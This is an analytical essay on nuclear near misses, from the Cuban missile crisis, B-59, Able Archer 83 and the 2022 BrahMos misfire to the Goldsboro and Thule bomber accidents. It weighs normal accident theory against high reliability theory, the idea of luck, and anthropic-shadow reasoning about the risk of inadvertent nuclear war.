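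Yeltsin's statement is still first-hand testimony from the man who would have had to take part in a launch decision, and the lack of confirmation from a secretive military does not disprove it. But he claimed only to have used the terminal to talk. Even if he did, the procedure allowed only a preliminary command at that stage, and there is no account of that day in which he or anyone else sent one.

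## What happens when mistakes occur in a crisis or damage the weapons themselves?

Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war. Podvig counts this expectation among the reasons false alarms did no harm, because it let officers treat a sudden warning in peacetime as a malfunction. In a crisis, officers would not have that reason to dismiss a warning, because they would already have spent days preparing for an attack.

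Nuclear forces also operate differently in a crisis. Bombers fly with live weapons, ground crews load warheads that normally stay in storage, and commanders move people from routine jobs to urgent ones. These steps help a force survive a first strike, but they create more opportunities for accidents and leave fewer people free to catch them. Podvig adds that nobody can rehearse the particular chain of events a crisis will produce. But fear can make leaders more careful, and he sees some evidence of that in the war in Ukraine.

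### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for imminent war, and kept more than 60 nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Much of what is known about American mishaps during the crisis comes from Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which drew on declassified military records.

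Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Planners thought Soviet saboteurs might strike just before an attack, so the alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field, Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the klaxon signaling fighters to take off. The fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Their pilots knew there would be no drills during the alert, so they assumed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights and stopped them.

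The Volk Field fighters were meant to shoot down bombers over North America and could not have attacked the Soviet Union. The more likely disaster was a crash or an attack on an American bomber that the pilots failed to recognize.

The U-2 incident of 27 October brought American and Soviet forces closer to each other. Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole. The United States routinely used such flights to monitor Soviet nuclear tests and had not cancelled them for the crisis. The northern lights hid the stars he was steering by, and he strayed over the Chukotka peninsula in eastern Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to escort him home. The American fighters carried nuclear missiles because ground crews had swapped out the conventional ones when the alert began. Only orders prevented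 the pilots from firing them. The opposing fighters never met, and Maultsby, out of fuel, glided to a landing in Alaska. The next day Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

On the morning of 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. NORAD received the report too late to do anything except wait for the explosion, which did not come. The operators had been running a tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a satellite rose over the horizon, and they had confused the two. Normally another facility would have warned them about the satellite, but it had taken on other work for the crisis. Nearby radars that might have contradicted Moorestown were not operating.

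Simulated data misled NORAD in 1962 and again in 1979, but in 1962 there were missiles in Cuba, and the report described the attack people feared. It still fell far short of causing a launch, because it concerned a single missile and American leaders had no policy of answering one unconfirmed track with a nuclear strike.

### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. Most Soviet nuclear weapons were then in central storage, but naval crews took custody of theirs when the weapons went aboard, according to Podvig. No Soviet weapon yet had a coded lock.

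American ships and aircraft hunted the submarines for days and forced B-59 to the surface on 27 October. In the popular version of what followed, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire his nuclear torpedo, and one officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to consent. Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, told a conference in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to *Papers* in the Lawrence Journal-World.

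The surviving documents support only part of the B-59 account. Deck logs published by the National Security Archive show that American destroyers tracked the submarine and dropped practice depth charges to signal it, and that it surfaced that evening. In their draft report of December 1962, probably written by Arkhipov, the submarine commanders complained of overwhelming American forces but mentioned no incident aboard B-59. The archive thinks they meant to keep the incident secret.

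Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, spoke publicly about the B-59 incident only once, in 1997. His account, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, describes compartments at 50 degrees Celsius, sailors fainting, and several days of explosions from American signaling charges. The crew had only unreliable contact with Moscow and followed the crisis through fragments of American radio broadcasts. When B-59 surfaced, aircraft flew 20 to 30 meters above it and fired cannon past it. Arkhipov said a captain might instinctively have dived, and once underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it: "That is war." But a searchlight had blinded the captain, Savitsky, who could give no order until his sight returned and he saw that the shots were going wide. Arkhipov did not mention a nuclear torpedo on his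 own boat or any part he had played in restraining Savitsky.

The rest depends on recollections that appeared more than 30 years later. Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intercept team, described an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a fuller version in 2012. He said Savitsky thought war had started and called for an urgent dive and for the torpedo. But a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

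Two other crew members also said that Savitsky had called for the weapon, but none of these witnesses saw the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was not on the submarine. Their agreement makes it plausible that Savitsky gave some kind of order, and Arkhipov had reasons to avoid the subject in front of fellow veterans. The evidence for a formal vote or veto is much weaker. In Ketov's account, Arkhipov calmed the frightened Savitsky, and had time to do so because a stairway was blocked.

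It is also uncertain whether a nuclear torpedo fired at the American ships would have led to a general nuclear war, as the 2002 news report assumed. Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond to the destruction of warships at sea, a decision he dreaded. Arkhipov cited a memoir by Kennedy's brother Robert, in which the president asks whether there is some way to avoid having the first exchange with a Russian submarine.

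### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians still argue about whether Soviet leaders thought it might be cover for a real attack.

The claim that they did came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He remembered a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases, and he concluded that Moscow feared a countdown to nuclear war had begun. KGB stations were already looking for signs of a surprise attack under a program called RYaN.

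In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House, largely took his side. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the board's report after a 12-year fight for its release. The board drew on American intelligence files and more than 75 interviews. It found that the Soviet side had flown more than 36 intelligence missions to monitor the exercise, suspended other military flights from 4 to 10 November, and used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

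Some features of the exercise could have caused alarm. NATO had changed its message formats for the move to nuclear war, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles answered with documents from the Soviet Union's former allies. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and reported that its nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. A general on the Soviet General Staff said his side listened to NATO's nuclear release circuits and expected to recognize a real order. The Politburo held an emergency meeting when Soviet fighters shot down the Korean airliner in September, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. A month before the exercise, RYaN was still the responsibility of the KGB's research institute. Miles points out that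 nearly all the evidence for a scare traces back to Gordievsky, and that no one has found his telegram.

Miles also argues that Warsaw Pact forces ended their alert on 9 November, the day the scenario turned nuclear, and that frightened leaders would hardly have done so. Conflicting dates weaken this argument. Elsewhere in the same article he dates the nuclear phase to 7–11 November, and the board says the flight suspension lasted until the 10th. The dates of the exercise itself are also disputed. A British intelligence report from 1984 gave them as 2–11 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) rejects those dates, citing an American Air Force report written after the exercise.

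Documents released later have shifted the dispute to what happened at a few air bases. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for American air forces in Europe in 1983, saw signs of a Soviet alert during the exercise and advised against raising the American alert level. In a January 1989 memo, he wrote that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The National Security Archive reports that the State Department published the memo in 2021 and deleted it from its official history in 2025, after courts had allowed the CIA to withhold the original.

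Some readers took the memo to mean that Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland were loaded with nuclear bombs. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, replied that the memo describes aircraft with jamming pods for self-protection and does not prove that they carried live weapons. He also repeated an argument from a 1984 American intelligence estimate that Moscow would have alerted far more than a few air units if it had expected war.

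Miles has the better case about the top leadership. His witnesses had reasons to play down any panic, and the KGB's archives remain closed, but those who believe the scare was real have no document showing that a senior leader expected an attack. Their strongest Soviet document is a confidential military article from February 1984 complaining that NATO's exercises were hard to tell from preparations for large-scale aggression. A staff officer could have written that to urge vigilance without believing that war was near.

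The board's case is better on the air units, whose unusual activity Western analysts had trouble explaining at the time. This activity created a danger whatever the Politburo believed. If Perroots had recommended a matching alert, Soviet commanders would have seen real American forces getting ready during an exercise about nuclear release. In its reply to his memo, the CIA conceded that another officer might have recommended one, with "serious escalatory consequences". The board called his decision not to do so "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him how the Soviet leadership's thinking might have changed.

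### The missile India fired into Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which landed in a thinly populated part of Pakistan's Punjab province. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) reports that the missile was unarmed and hit neither a military target nor civilians.

India said nothing for two days. It then blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable" (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). The official inquiry instead found that three air force officers had departed from standard procedure, and the air force dismissed them (Janes, 2022). In 2024 the air force told a court that the missile's combat connectors had still been attached to a junction box (Editorji, *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards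 Pakistan*, 2024). One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court (Firstpost, *IAF officer approaches Delhi High Court against defence ministry, Air Force Chief*).

Pakistan did not fire back. Its military tracked the missile and announced the incident the next day, and its government protested the lack of an immediate warning from India and demanded a joint investigation. Restraint was easier because a single missile had landed without exploding, no others followed, and the two countries were not in a crisis. While the missile was in flight, Pakistani officers could not have known what it carried, and one official described the BrahMos to reporters as nuclear-capable. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that India's government later told the court how badly the incident might have ended. The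 government was defending the dismissals, so it had an interest in stressing the danger, but doing so contradicted its first description of the incident as a mere malfunction.

The same mistake would have been much harder to interpret in May 2025, when India and Pakistan were firing missiles and drones at each other. During that conflict, an explosion occurred in the Kirana Hills, an area near Pakistan's Sargodha air base that has long been linked to the country's nuclear program. Indian officers denied striking the hills. Business Today's *'Kirana Hills strike was inadvertent'* (2026) quotes V. P. Malik, a former Indian army chief, who attributes the blast to a loitering munition that was searching for radars. Such drones circle until they find a target, then dive on it. If Malik is right, an Indian weapon hit a sensitive nuclear area that no one had chosen as a target.

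### Airborne alert and the American bomb accidents

Accidents that damaged nuclear weapons mostly happened outside crises, but many resulted from preparations to survive a surprise attack. From the late 1950s Strategic Air Command feared that Soviet missiles would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it began flying B-52s with live hydrogen bombs. During the 1960s about a dozen were usually in the air. Flights lasted around 24 hours and required midair refueling. This practice, known as airborne alert, exposed complete nuclear weapons to the ordinary hazards of flying.

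Bomb design had changed in the same years. Crews had carried early bombs with the nuclear core separate and inserted it in flight, so a crash before insertion could not cause a nuclear explosion. Newer bombs had the core sealed inside, which made them quicker to use, but safety now depended on switches and on how the conventional explosive was arranged. That explosive has to go off at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly. In a bomb that is *one-point safe*, a fire or impact that sets off the explosive at a single point will scatter the core without a significant nuclear explosion.

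On 24 January 1961, a B-52 with a fuel leak broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. Two hydrogen bombs fell out, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had assumed that a bomb would leave the aircraft only if the crew released it. But as the plane came apart, it pulled out the first bomb's safing pins, just as a deliberate drop would have done. The bomb's generator started, its timer ran and its parachute opened. When it hit the ground, a crush switch in the nose sent the firing signal. The bomb did not detonate because the arm/safe switch, which the crew operated from the cockpit, was still set to safe and had blocked the current needed to activate the high-voltage battery.

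The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb broke apart in a muddy field. Its timer had not run out, so its high-voltage battery was inactive. Investigators were alarmed to find its arm/safe switch showing "armed". They concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the contacts behind it. Recovery crews never found part of the bomb's uranium.

Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969. He found that three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed to protect it, leaving one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" to prevent a catastrophe. He thought it credible that a short circuit during the breakup could have armed the bomb, and concluded that this model was not safe enough for airborne alert.

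On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its tanker over the Spanish coast near the village of Palomares, killing seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft. Four hydrogen bombs fell. One landed largely intact, and another sank in the Mediterranean and took the US Navy almost three months to recover. The conventional explosive in the other two went off on impact and spread plutonium over the village and its fields.

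**Thule, 1968.** On 21 January a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 near the Thule warning radar in Greenland because someone had put foam cushions next to a heating vent. Six of the seven men aboard survived, but the bomber crashed on the sea ice and the conventional explosive in all four of its bombs went off, again scattering plutonium. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, which is strong evidence for one-point safety but weaker evidence for the electrical safeguards that had come close to failing at Goldsboro. The Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert almost immediately after Thule. By then it had hundreds of missiles in hardened silos and needed the flights much less.

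On 18 September 1980, a technician working on a Titan II missile in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell some 70 feet and pierced a fuel tank. Crews could keep the Titan II fueled and ready to launch, but its liquid propellants ignite on contact with each other. About eight hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 people. The blast threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, and the warhead landed nearby without detonating or leaking radioactive material.

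### The Soviet record

The Soviet Union never kept nuclear-armed bombers on alert, either in the air or on the ground. According to Podvig, its bombers apparently took off with nuclear weapons only for tests, and in one known case a plane landed with its bomb after a test was called off. A Soviet accident like the one at Palomares was therefore very unlikely, regardless of how well Soviet bombs were built.

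Soviet missiles had accidents much like the one at Damascus. Two armed missiles exploded in their silos in 1967, early in the deployment of the SS-11. According to an official account, these were the only such cases. Crews installed warheads only after a missile was in its silo and fueled, so the riskiest work took place without a warhead. Submarine crews did not have this protection, and in September 1977, at Vilyuchinsk on the Kamchatka peninsula, a mistake while loading an armed missile damaged its fuel tanks. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its warhead landed in the water, undamaged.

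The Soviet Union also lost three nuclear-armed submarines at sea, along with 25 nuclear weapons. Its crews patrolled continuously, and submarine operations were dangerous even without an enemy. The American submarine *Scorpion* sank in 1968 with two nuclear torpedoes aboard. The danger continued after the Cold War. In December 2011 the Russian submarine *Ekaterinburg* caught fire in dry dock, possibly with 16 missiles and 64 warheads aboard, though Russia has never confirmed this.

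Podvig found no account of an accident involving the Soviet Union's shorter-range weapons, although crews moved large numbers of them between storage sites, mostly by rail. Thousands were returned to Russia during the Soviet collapse, apparently without incident. Some accidents may never have been reported, so a direct comparison of American and Soviet accident totals is unreliable. The absence of bomber crashes is easier to trust because Soviet bombers did not fly armed patrols.

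### Why one explosion need not start a war

A detonation at Goldsboro would have killed a great many people, but it would probably not have started a war. No radar would have tracked a missile, no second explosion would have followed, and the Air Force would soon have realized that one of its own bombers had gone missing there. American forces would have remained almost entirely intact, so the president would have lost nothing by waiting. On Podvig's account, Soviet leaders might likewise have dismissed a lone explosion as an accident. Their warning system distinguished a single target from a group of targets and a massive launch.

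An explosion at Thule would have been harder to interpret. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling there so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the base had been attacked or only its communications had failed. In January 1968, that bomber crashed. If one of its bombs had detonated close to the base, the United States could have lost both the radar and the observer while blast sensors reported a nuclear explosion where an attack might well begin. No confrontation was under way, so officers would have had good reason to wait for more evidence. They might have had less reason to wait during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when the same flights were circling Thule.

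## Do near misses show that safeguards work or that luck held?

The B-52 circling over Thule backed up sensors that NORAD had already put at the base to report a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command (SAC) added the bomber because it wanted to be certain of its warning and to control the source. Sagan, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a published debate with his fellow political scientist Kenneth Waltz, writes that nobody at the Pentagon or SAC had imagined that a nuclear accident aboard the plane could be mistaken for an attack. Even after the 1968 crash ended the airborne alert, SAC planned to send armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

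No bomb produced a nuclear explosion in 1968. This suggests that safeguards work, because the bombs' design did what engineers had intended. But a safety measure had also created a danger that its planners missed, which suggests that the world was lucky. Most near misses can be read either way, and two schools of research on hazardous organizations have argued over which reading is right.

### Normal accidents

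The pessimistic school follows normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow summarizes in *Accidents, Normal*. He developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators, so engineers add alarms and backups. Occasionally two or more minor failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw and defeat the backups. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the way the system is built, not because it happens often.

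Two properties make a system prone to these accidents:

- **Interactive complexity.** The parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot easily see or understand, for example because they share a connection or because instruments measure conditions only indirectly.
- **Tight coupling.** Steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

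A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so if it fails, people can understand why. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow puts nuclear weapons and military early warning in the same category.

At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. However, the instruments gave correct but misleading readings. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made things worse, and over half the core melted.

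Perrow also saw a conflict over who should make decisions. A tightly coupled system needs quick decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, but a complex one needs decisions from the people closest to the fault, who have the best chance of understanding it. He doubted that an organization could do both. This conflict is severe in nuclear command. In the United States only the president can order a launch, but in 1979 and 1980 duty officers several levels below recognized the false data.

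Adding backups does not necessarily help. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had a second set of rubber seals in case the first failed. The first seal's failure led the second to fail. The spare had also made managers confident enough to launch in cold weather. When one cause disables several safeguards together, engineers call this a common-mode or common-cause failure.

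Sagan later identified two more ways extra protection can backfire, using guards at nuclear sites as his example. Each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security force, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. But Bunn points out in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that this shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. More guards might still make a plant considerably safer, and the same is true of sensors and command posts.

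### Organizations that rarely fail

The optimistic school studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the crews of American aircraft carriers. Its founders, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, concluded that the right practices can make an organization highly reliable. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the usual ones. Leaders put safety first and keep saying so, several independent channels carry information and decisions, and people close to a danger have the authority to respond. The organization trains constantly, rehearses failures in simulations and learns from its near misses.

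This school would treat the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as successes because several command posts compared what they saw, officers questioned the computer's warnings, and NORAD changed its equipment afterwards. Perrow's followers would point out that NORAD's own test data and message device had caused the alarms.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear forces. He chose a case that should have favored high reliability theory, because national leaders gave the highest priority to preventing accidental war, the forces had ample money, and military discipline gave commanders unusual control over their staff. If the theory failed here, it would be hard to trust for organizations with fewer of these advantages.

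In a later summary, Sagan explains why each of the three methods on which high reliability depends can fail: backups, learning from mistakes and a strong safety culture. He added politics to Perrow's account. People inside a large organization disagree about how much safety is worth, and some care more about output, budgets or careers. Commanders may add a backup because it brings their unit money and independence. After an accident they prefer to blame an operator, since firing someone is cheaper than redesigning a procedure. Operators know this, so they have good reason not to report mistakes. Strong loyalty can make this worse by encouraging people to protect the organization's reputation.

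Some of his evidence came from the Cuban missile crisis. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, SAC secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and misread the launch.

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so they could launch them immediately on their own authority. This broke the safety rules, and someone altered the evidence to keep the investigation after the crisis from revealing it to higher authorities. Sagan found that the military changed none of the relevant procedures after these incidents or after the false report of a missile heading for Tampa. American commands repeated many of the same risky practices when they went on alert during the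 Arab-Israeli war of October 1973.

Perrow thought Sagan's study showed that high reliability theory was inadequate, but Sagan judged the military less harshly than that suggests. In a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that it had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", though with less than people believed at the time. He blamed the always/never problem more than the organization.

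### Why the argument did not end there

Leveson and colleagues, who approach safety as engineers, were not satisfied with either theory. They noted that readers could take Sagan's collection of near misses as proof that the world had been lucky or that the system was well defended. If Perrow had classified industries correctly, they argued, nuclear weapons should have had a high accident rate, but there had been no accidental detonation in more than 60 years. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by its accident rate, which would make the theory circular.

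They were just as critical of the optimists' examples. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between aircraft, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. Its record therefore shows little about a system in which officers have only minutes to judge whether an attack is real. The optimists had also studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could easily delay or divert a landing.

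Perrow explained the absence of a catastrophe by arguing that disasters are rare because many conditions have to coincide. In 1984 a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because other conditions, such as a dense population close by, were absent. Perrow therefore had reason to expect a long run of near misses before a catastrophe. But this explanation makes his theory hard to refute, since a clean record fits it as well as a disaster would. The optimists' view is also hard to refute if they count every near miss as a success.

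Asking whether the safeguards worked as each side predicts is a better way to judge the dispute. NORAD's record on learning is mixed. Simulated data misled its officers in 1962 and again in 1979, but it corrected the weaknesses that the June 1980 alarms exposed. It seems to have learned how to prevent the last fault from recurring, but much less about preventing similar ones. This supports Sagan's argument about the limits of learning, though it does not show that a catastrophe is inevitable.

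Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow was right about the weaknesses of redundancy, but that engineers have better options, the best of which is to remove the hazard. When the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert, it ended the risk of another crash like Palomares or Thule. Adding another switch to each bomb would only have reduced the risk of a detonation, and a crash would still have scattered plutonium.

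### What would count as luck

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by Pelopidas and several colleagues, drew on declassified documents, testimony and interviews and concluded that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". In later work, Pelopidas defines luck more precisely. An escape is lucky if the controls meant to prevent an explosion did not produce it, either because they played no part or because they had failed. The danger must also have been real, so that events would probably have continued without the lucky factor, and that factor must be something nobody had arranged or could count on next time.

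The blocked stairway on the submarine B-59 would count as luck if Ketov's account is accurate and Savitsky would otherwise have fired. The mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s would also have counted as luck if it had been more dangerous, because nearly all the Soviet command centers avoided trouble by departing from procedure.

The false alarm of September 1983 is harder to classify. According to a study by Chatham House, the London policy institute, Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill. He had an engineering background and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. His console showed the warning at the highest level of reliability, which made him suspicious because the system should not have been able to reach that level in those conditions. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, and another officer might well have reported the alarm as a real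 attack.

Petrov was therefore on duty by chance, but his presence was lucky only if a different report would have changed the outcome. Podvig thinks the General Staff would probably have recognized the alarm as false anyway, because everyone knew the system was unreliable. Chatham House reports that 12 of the warning satellites had already failed by then. But nobody had planned to prevent war by having officers distrust the system, so by Pelopidas's standard, an escape that depended on their distrust would also be partly lucky.

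### The case that several barriers remained

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, takes the opposite view. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful and responsible. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also skeptical of nuclear alarmism and thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

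Part of this disagreement is about whether human judgment counts as a safeguard or as luck. Tertrais counts an officer's caution among the reasons the world was safe, while Pelopidas would ask whether anyone had ensured that the officer would be cautious. Armed forces choose, train and post duty officers to question the data, so an officer's doubts are not pure chance. But no procedure guarantees that the officer on duty will have doubts, or that a superior will listen.

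The rest of the disagreement is factual and can be settled only case by case. A useful test is to list the barriers remaining between the error and a nuclear explosion, then ask whether one fault could have removed them all.

| Incident | Barriers that remained | Could one fault have removed them all? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 (first bomb) | One low-voltage switch | Yes. A safety supervisor thought a short circuit could have done it |
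| Submarine B-59, 1962 | The captain's second thoughts, Arkhipov, the torpedo officer | Possibly, if all three men had believed that war had begun |
| NORAD, November 1979 and June 1980 | Direct sensor feeds, senior officers, the president | No such technical fault has come to light |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Petrov, the General Staff, the leadership, the wait for explosions | Not a software error alone |

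The test separates incidents that popular lists tend to treat as equally close calls. Goldsboro came nearest to a nuclear explosion, although an explosion there would probably not have started a war. The American false alarms could have led to a much larger disaster, but much more would have had to go wrong first. Tertrais's reading fits the false alarms well but fits Goldsboro and B-59 badly.

Whether barriers fail independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose three barriers each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. If a shared cause also disables all three one time in 50, the chance of total failure rises to about 2.1 percent, roughly 21 times the chance with independent failures alone. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

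The 1983 alarm shows how hard it is to establish whether safeguards are independent of one another. According to Chatham House, Petrov found that readings from other satellites matched the warning, and bad weather prevented a visual check. If so, several apparent confirmations may have come from the same mistake, and one safeguard was missing. According to Podvig, the crew looked at a picture from the satellite's sensors that did not support the alarm, which would mean that the visual check worked.

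Fear can also be a shared cause of failure. In a crisis, duty officers, generals and political leaders have all read the same intelligence and may all expect an attack, so they may not act as separate checks. A decision to launch on warning is another shared cause, because it removes the wait for explosions, which was the only barrier in Soviet procedure that did not depend on anyone's judgment of the data. Anyone applying the test to a peacetime false alarm should repeat it assuming both a shared fear of attack and a decision to launch on warning.

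### What the record leaves out

Nobody has a complete list of near misses. *USAF Nuclear Accidents prior to 1967*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, says that the journalist Eric Schlosser asked the US government for records of nuclear weapons incidents in the ten years to 1967 and received 245 pages. According to the post, one of the incidents appears to be missing from Sagan's book, although Sagan had made similar inquiries two decades earlier.

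The Soviet record is much thinner. The 1983 alarm became public only in the 1990s, through a retired general's memoir. In a 2004 interview quoted by Chatham House, Petrov said that if the military had decorated him, someone would have had to take the blame for the false alarm, above all the eminent scientists who had built the system. Podvig adds that secrecy between parts of the nuclear establishment hinders learning from such incidents, so the people most able to prevent another may never hear about them.

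Almost all known early-warning alarms come from the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia. Those countries had the largest forces and warning systems, so they probably had the most alarms, but it would be surprising if the other seven nuclear-armed states had had none. India's accidental missile launch in 2022 became public because the missile landed in Pakistan. If it had landed in an empty part of India, the government would have had little reason to announce it.

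Some dangerous moments go unrecorded because nobody recognized them as dangerous. The officers who launched the test missile from Vandenberg thought they were following a schedule. It is unknown whether anyone in Moscow noticed the launch or how they interpreted it.

These gaps make near misses look rarer than they were, but other errors make the known cases look more dangerous. Journalists and memoirists have an incentive to tell a dramatic story, and popular accounts still treat Yeltsin's briefcase and the vote on B-59 as established facts. The errors do not cancel out, because exaggerating how close the known cases came to disaster does not correct the undercount.

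### Histories with nobody left to study them

Even if every archive were open, the historical record could still mislead. However dangerous the past was, historians will never find a nuclear war that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to study it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010 and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers.

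Suppose our world is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In a safe world, the chance of getting from 1945 to today without nuclear war is 90 percent, and in a dangerous one it is 30 percent. A past without war is three times as likely in the safe world, so under ordinary reasoning, seeing no war raises the probability that our world is safe from 50 to 75 percent. But if any war would have killed everyone, every observer in either world sees a past without war, and under the anthropic shadow argument the probability stays at 50 percent.

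Nuclear war would very probably leave survivors, though, and some of them would write its history. If 40 percent of people survived a war in this example, and each possible history were weighted by the number of people left in it, the probability of living in the safe world would be about 65 percent. Selection would therefore weaken the evidence from a peaceful past without eliminating it, and the effect would be smaller if more people survived.

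The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejected the argument in 2024, denying that the anthropic shadow biases risk estimates in the way survivorship bias does. A thought experiment by John Leslie helps explain why someone might doubt the argument. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and every shot misses. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, humanity was more likely to survive if the risk was low, so people can treat survival as evidence of low risk even though they could not have observed the alternative.

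This objection seems especially strong for nuclear weapons. Many people who were alive in 1945 could have written down how dangerous they thought the coming decades would be, and those still alive have learned something by surviving. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence, but a historian of nuclear accidents can leave most of that dispute aside. A false alarm that ended with a phone call killed nobody, so selection could have hidden only the alarms that went further.

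## How likely is a nuclear war started by a false alarm?

No nuclear war has ever begun with a false alarm, so researchers cannot calculate the annual probability of one from past cases. They have instead estimated it from the absence of war, the record of near misses and their own judgment. The most detailed published model gives an average of 1 or 2 percent per year, depending on whether leaders might launch in calm times. In the more pessimistic case, the estimates range from 0.02 to 7 percent. Much of the result comes from statistical assumptions rather than from facts about radars, computers or presidents.

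Many of the estimates in circulation cover all nuclear war, including deliberate first strikes and conventional wars that escalate. They should therefore be higher than estimates for inadvertent war alone.

### What 66 years without such a war can show

The United States began using radar to warn of missiles in about 1960, and no false alarm has led to a nuclear war in the 66 years since. The simplest calculation treats each year as a trial with the same unknown probability of war. It starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each probability seemed before any evidence, and updates it. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. With this prior, the average estimate after *n* years without a war is 1/(*n* + 2), which for 66 years is 1/68, or about 1.5 percent a year.

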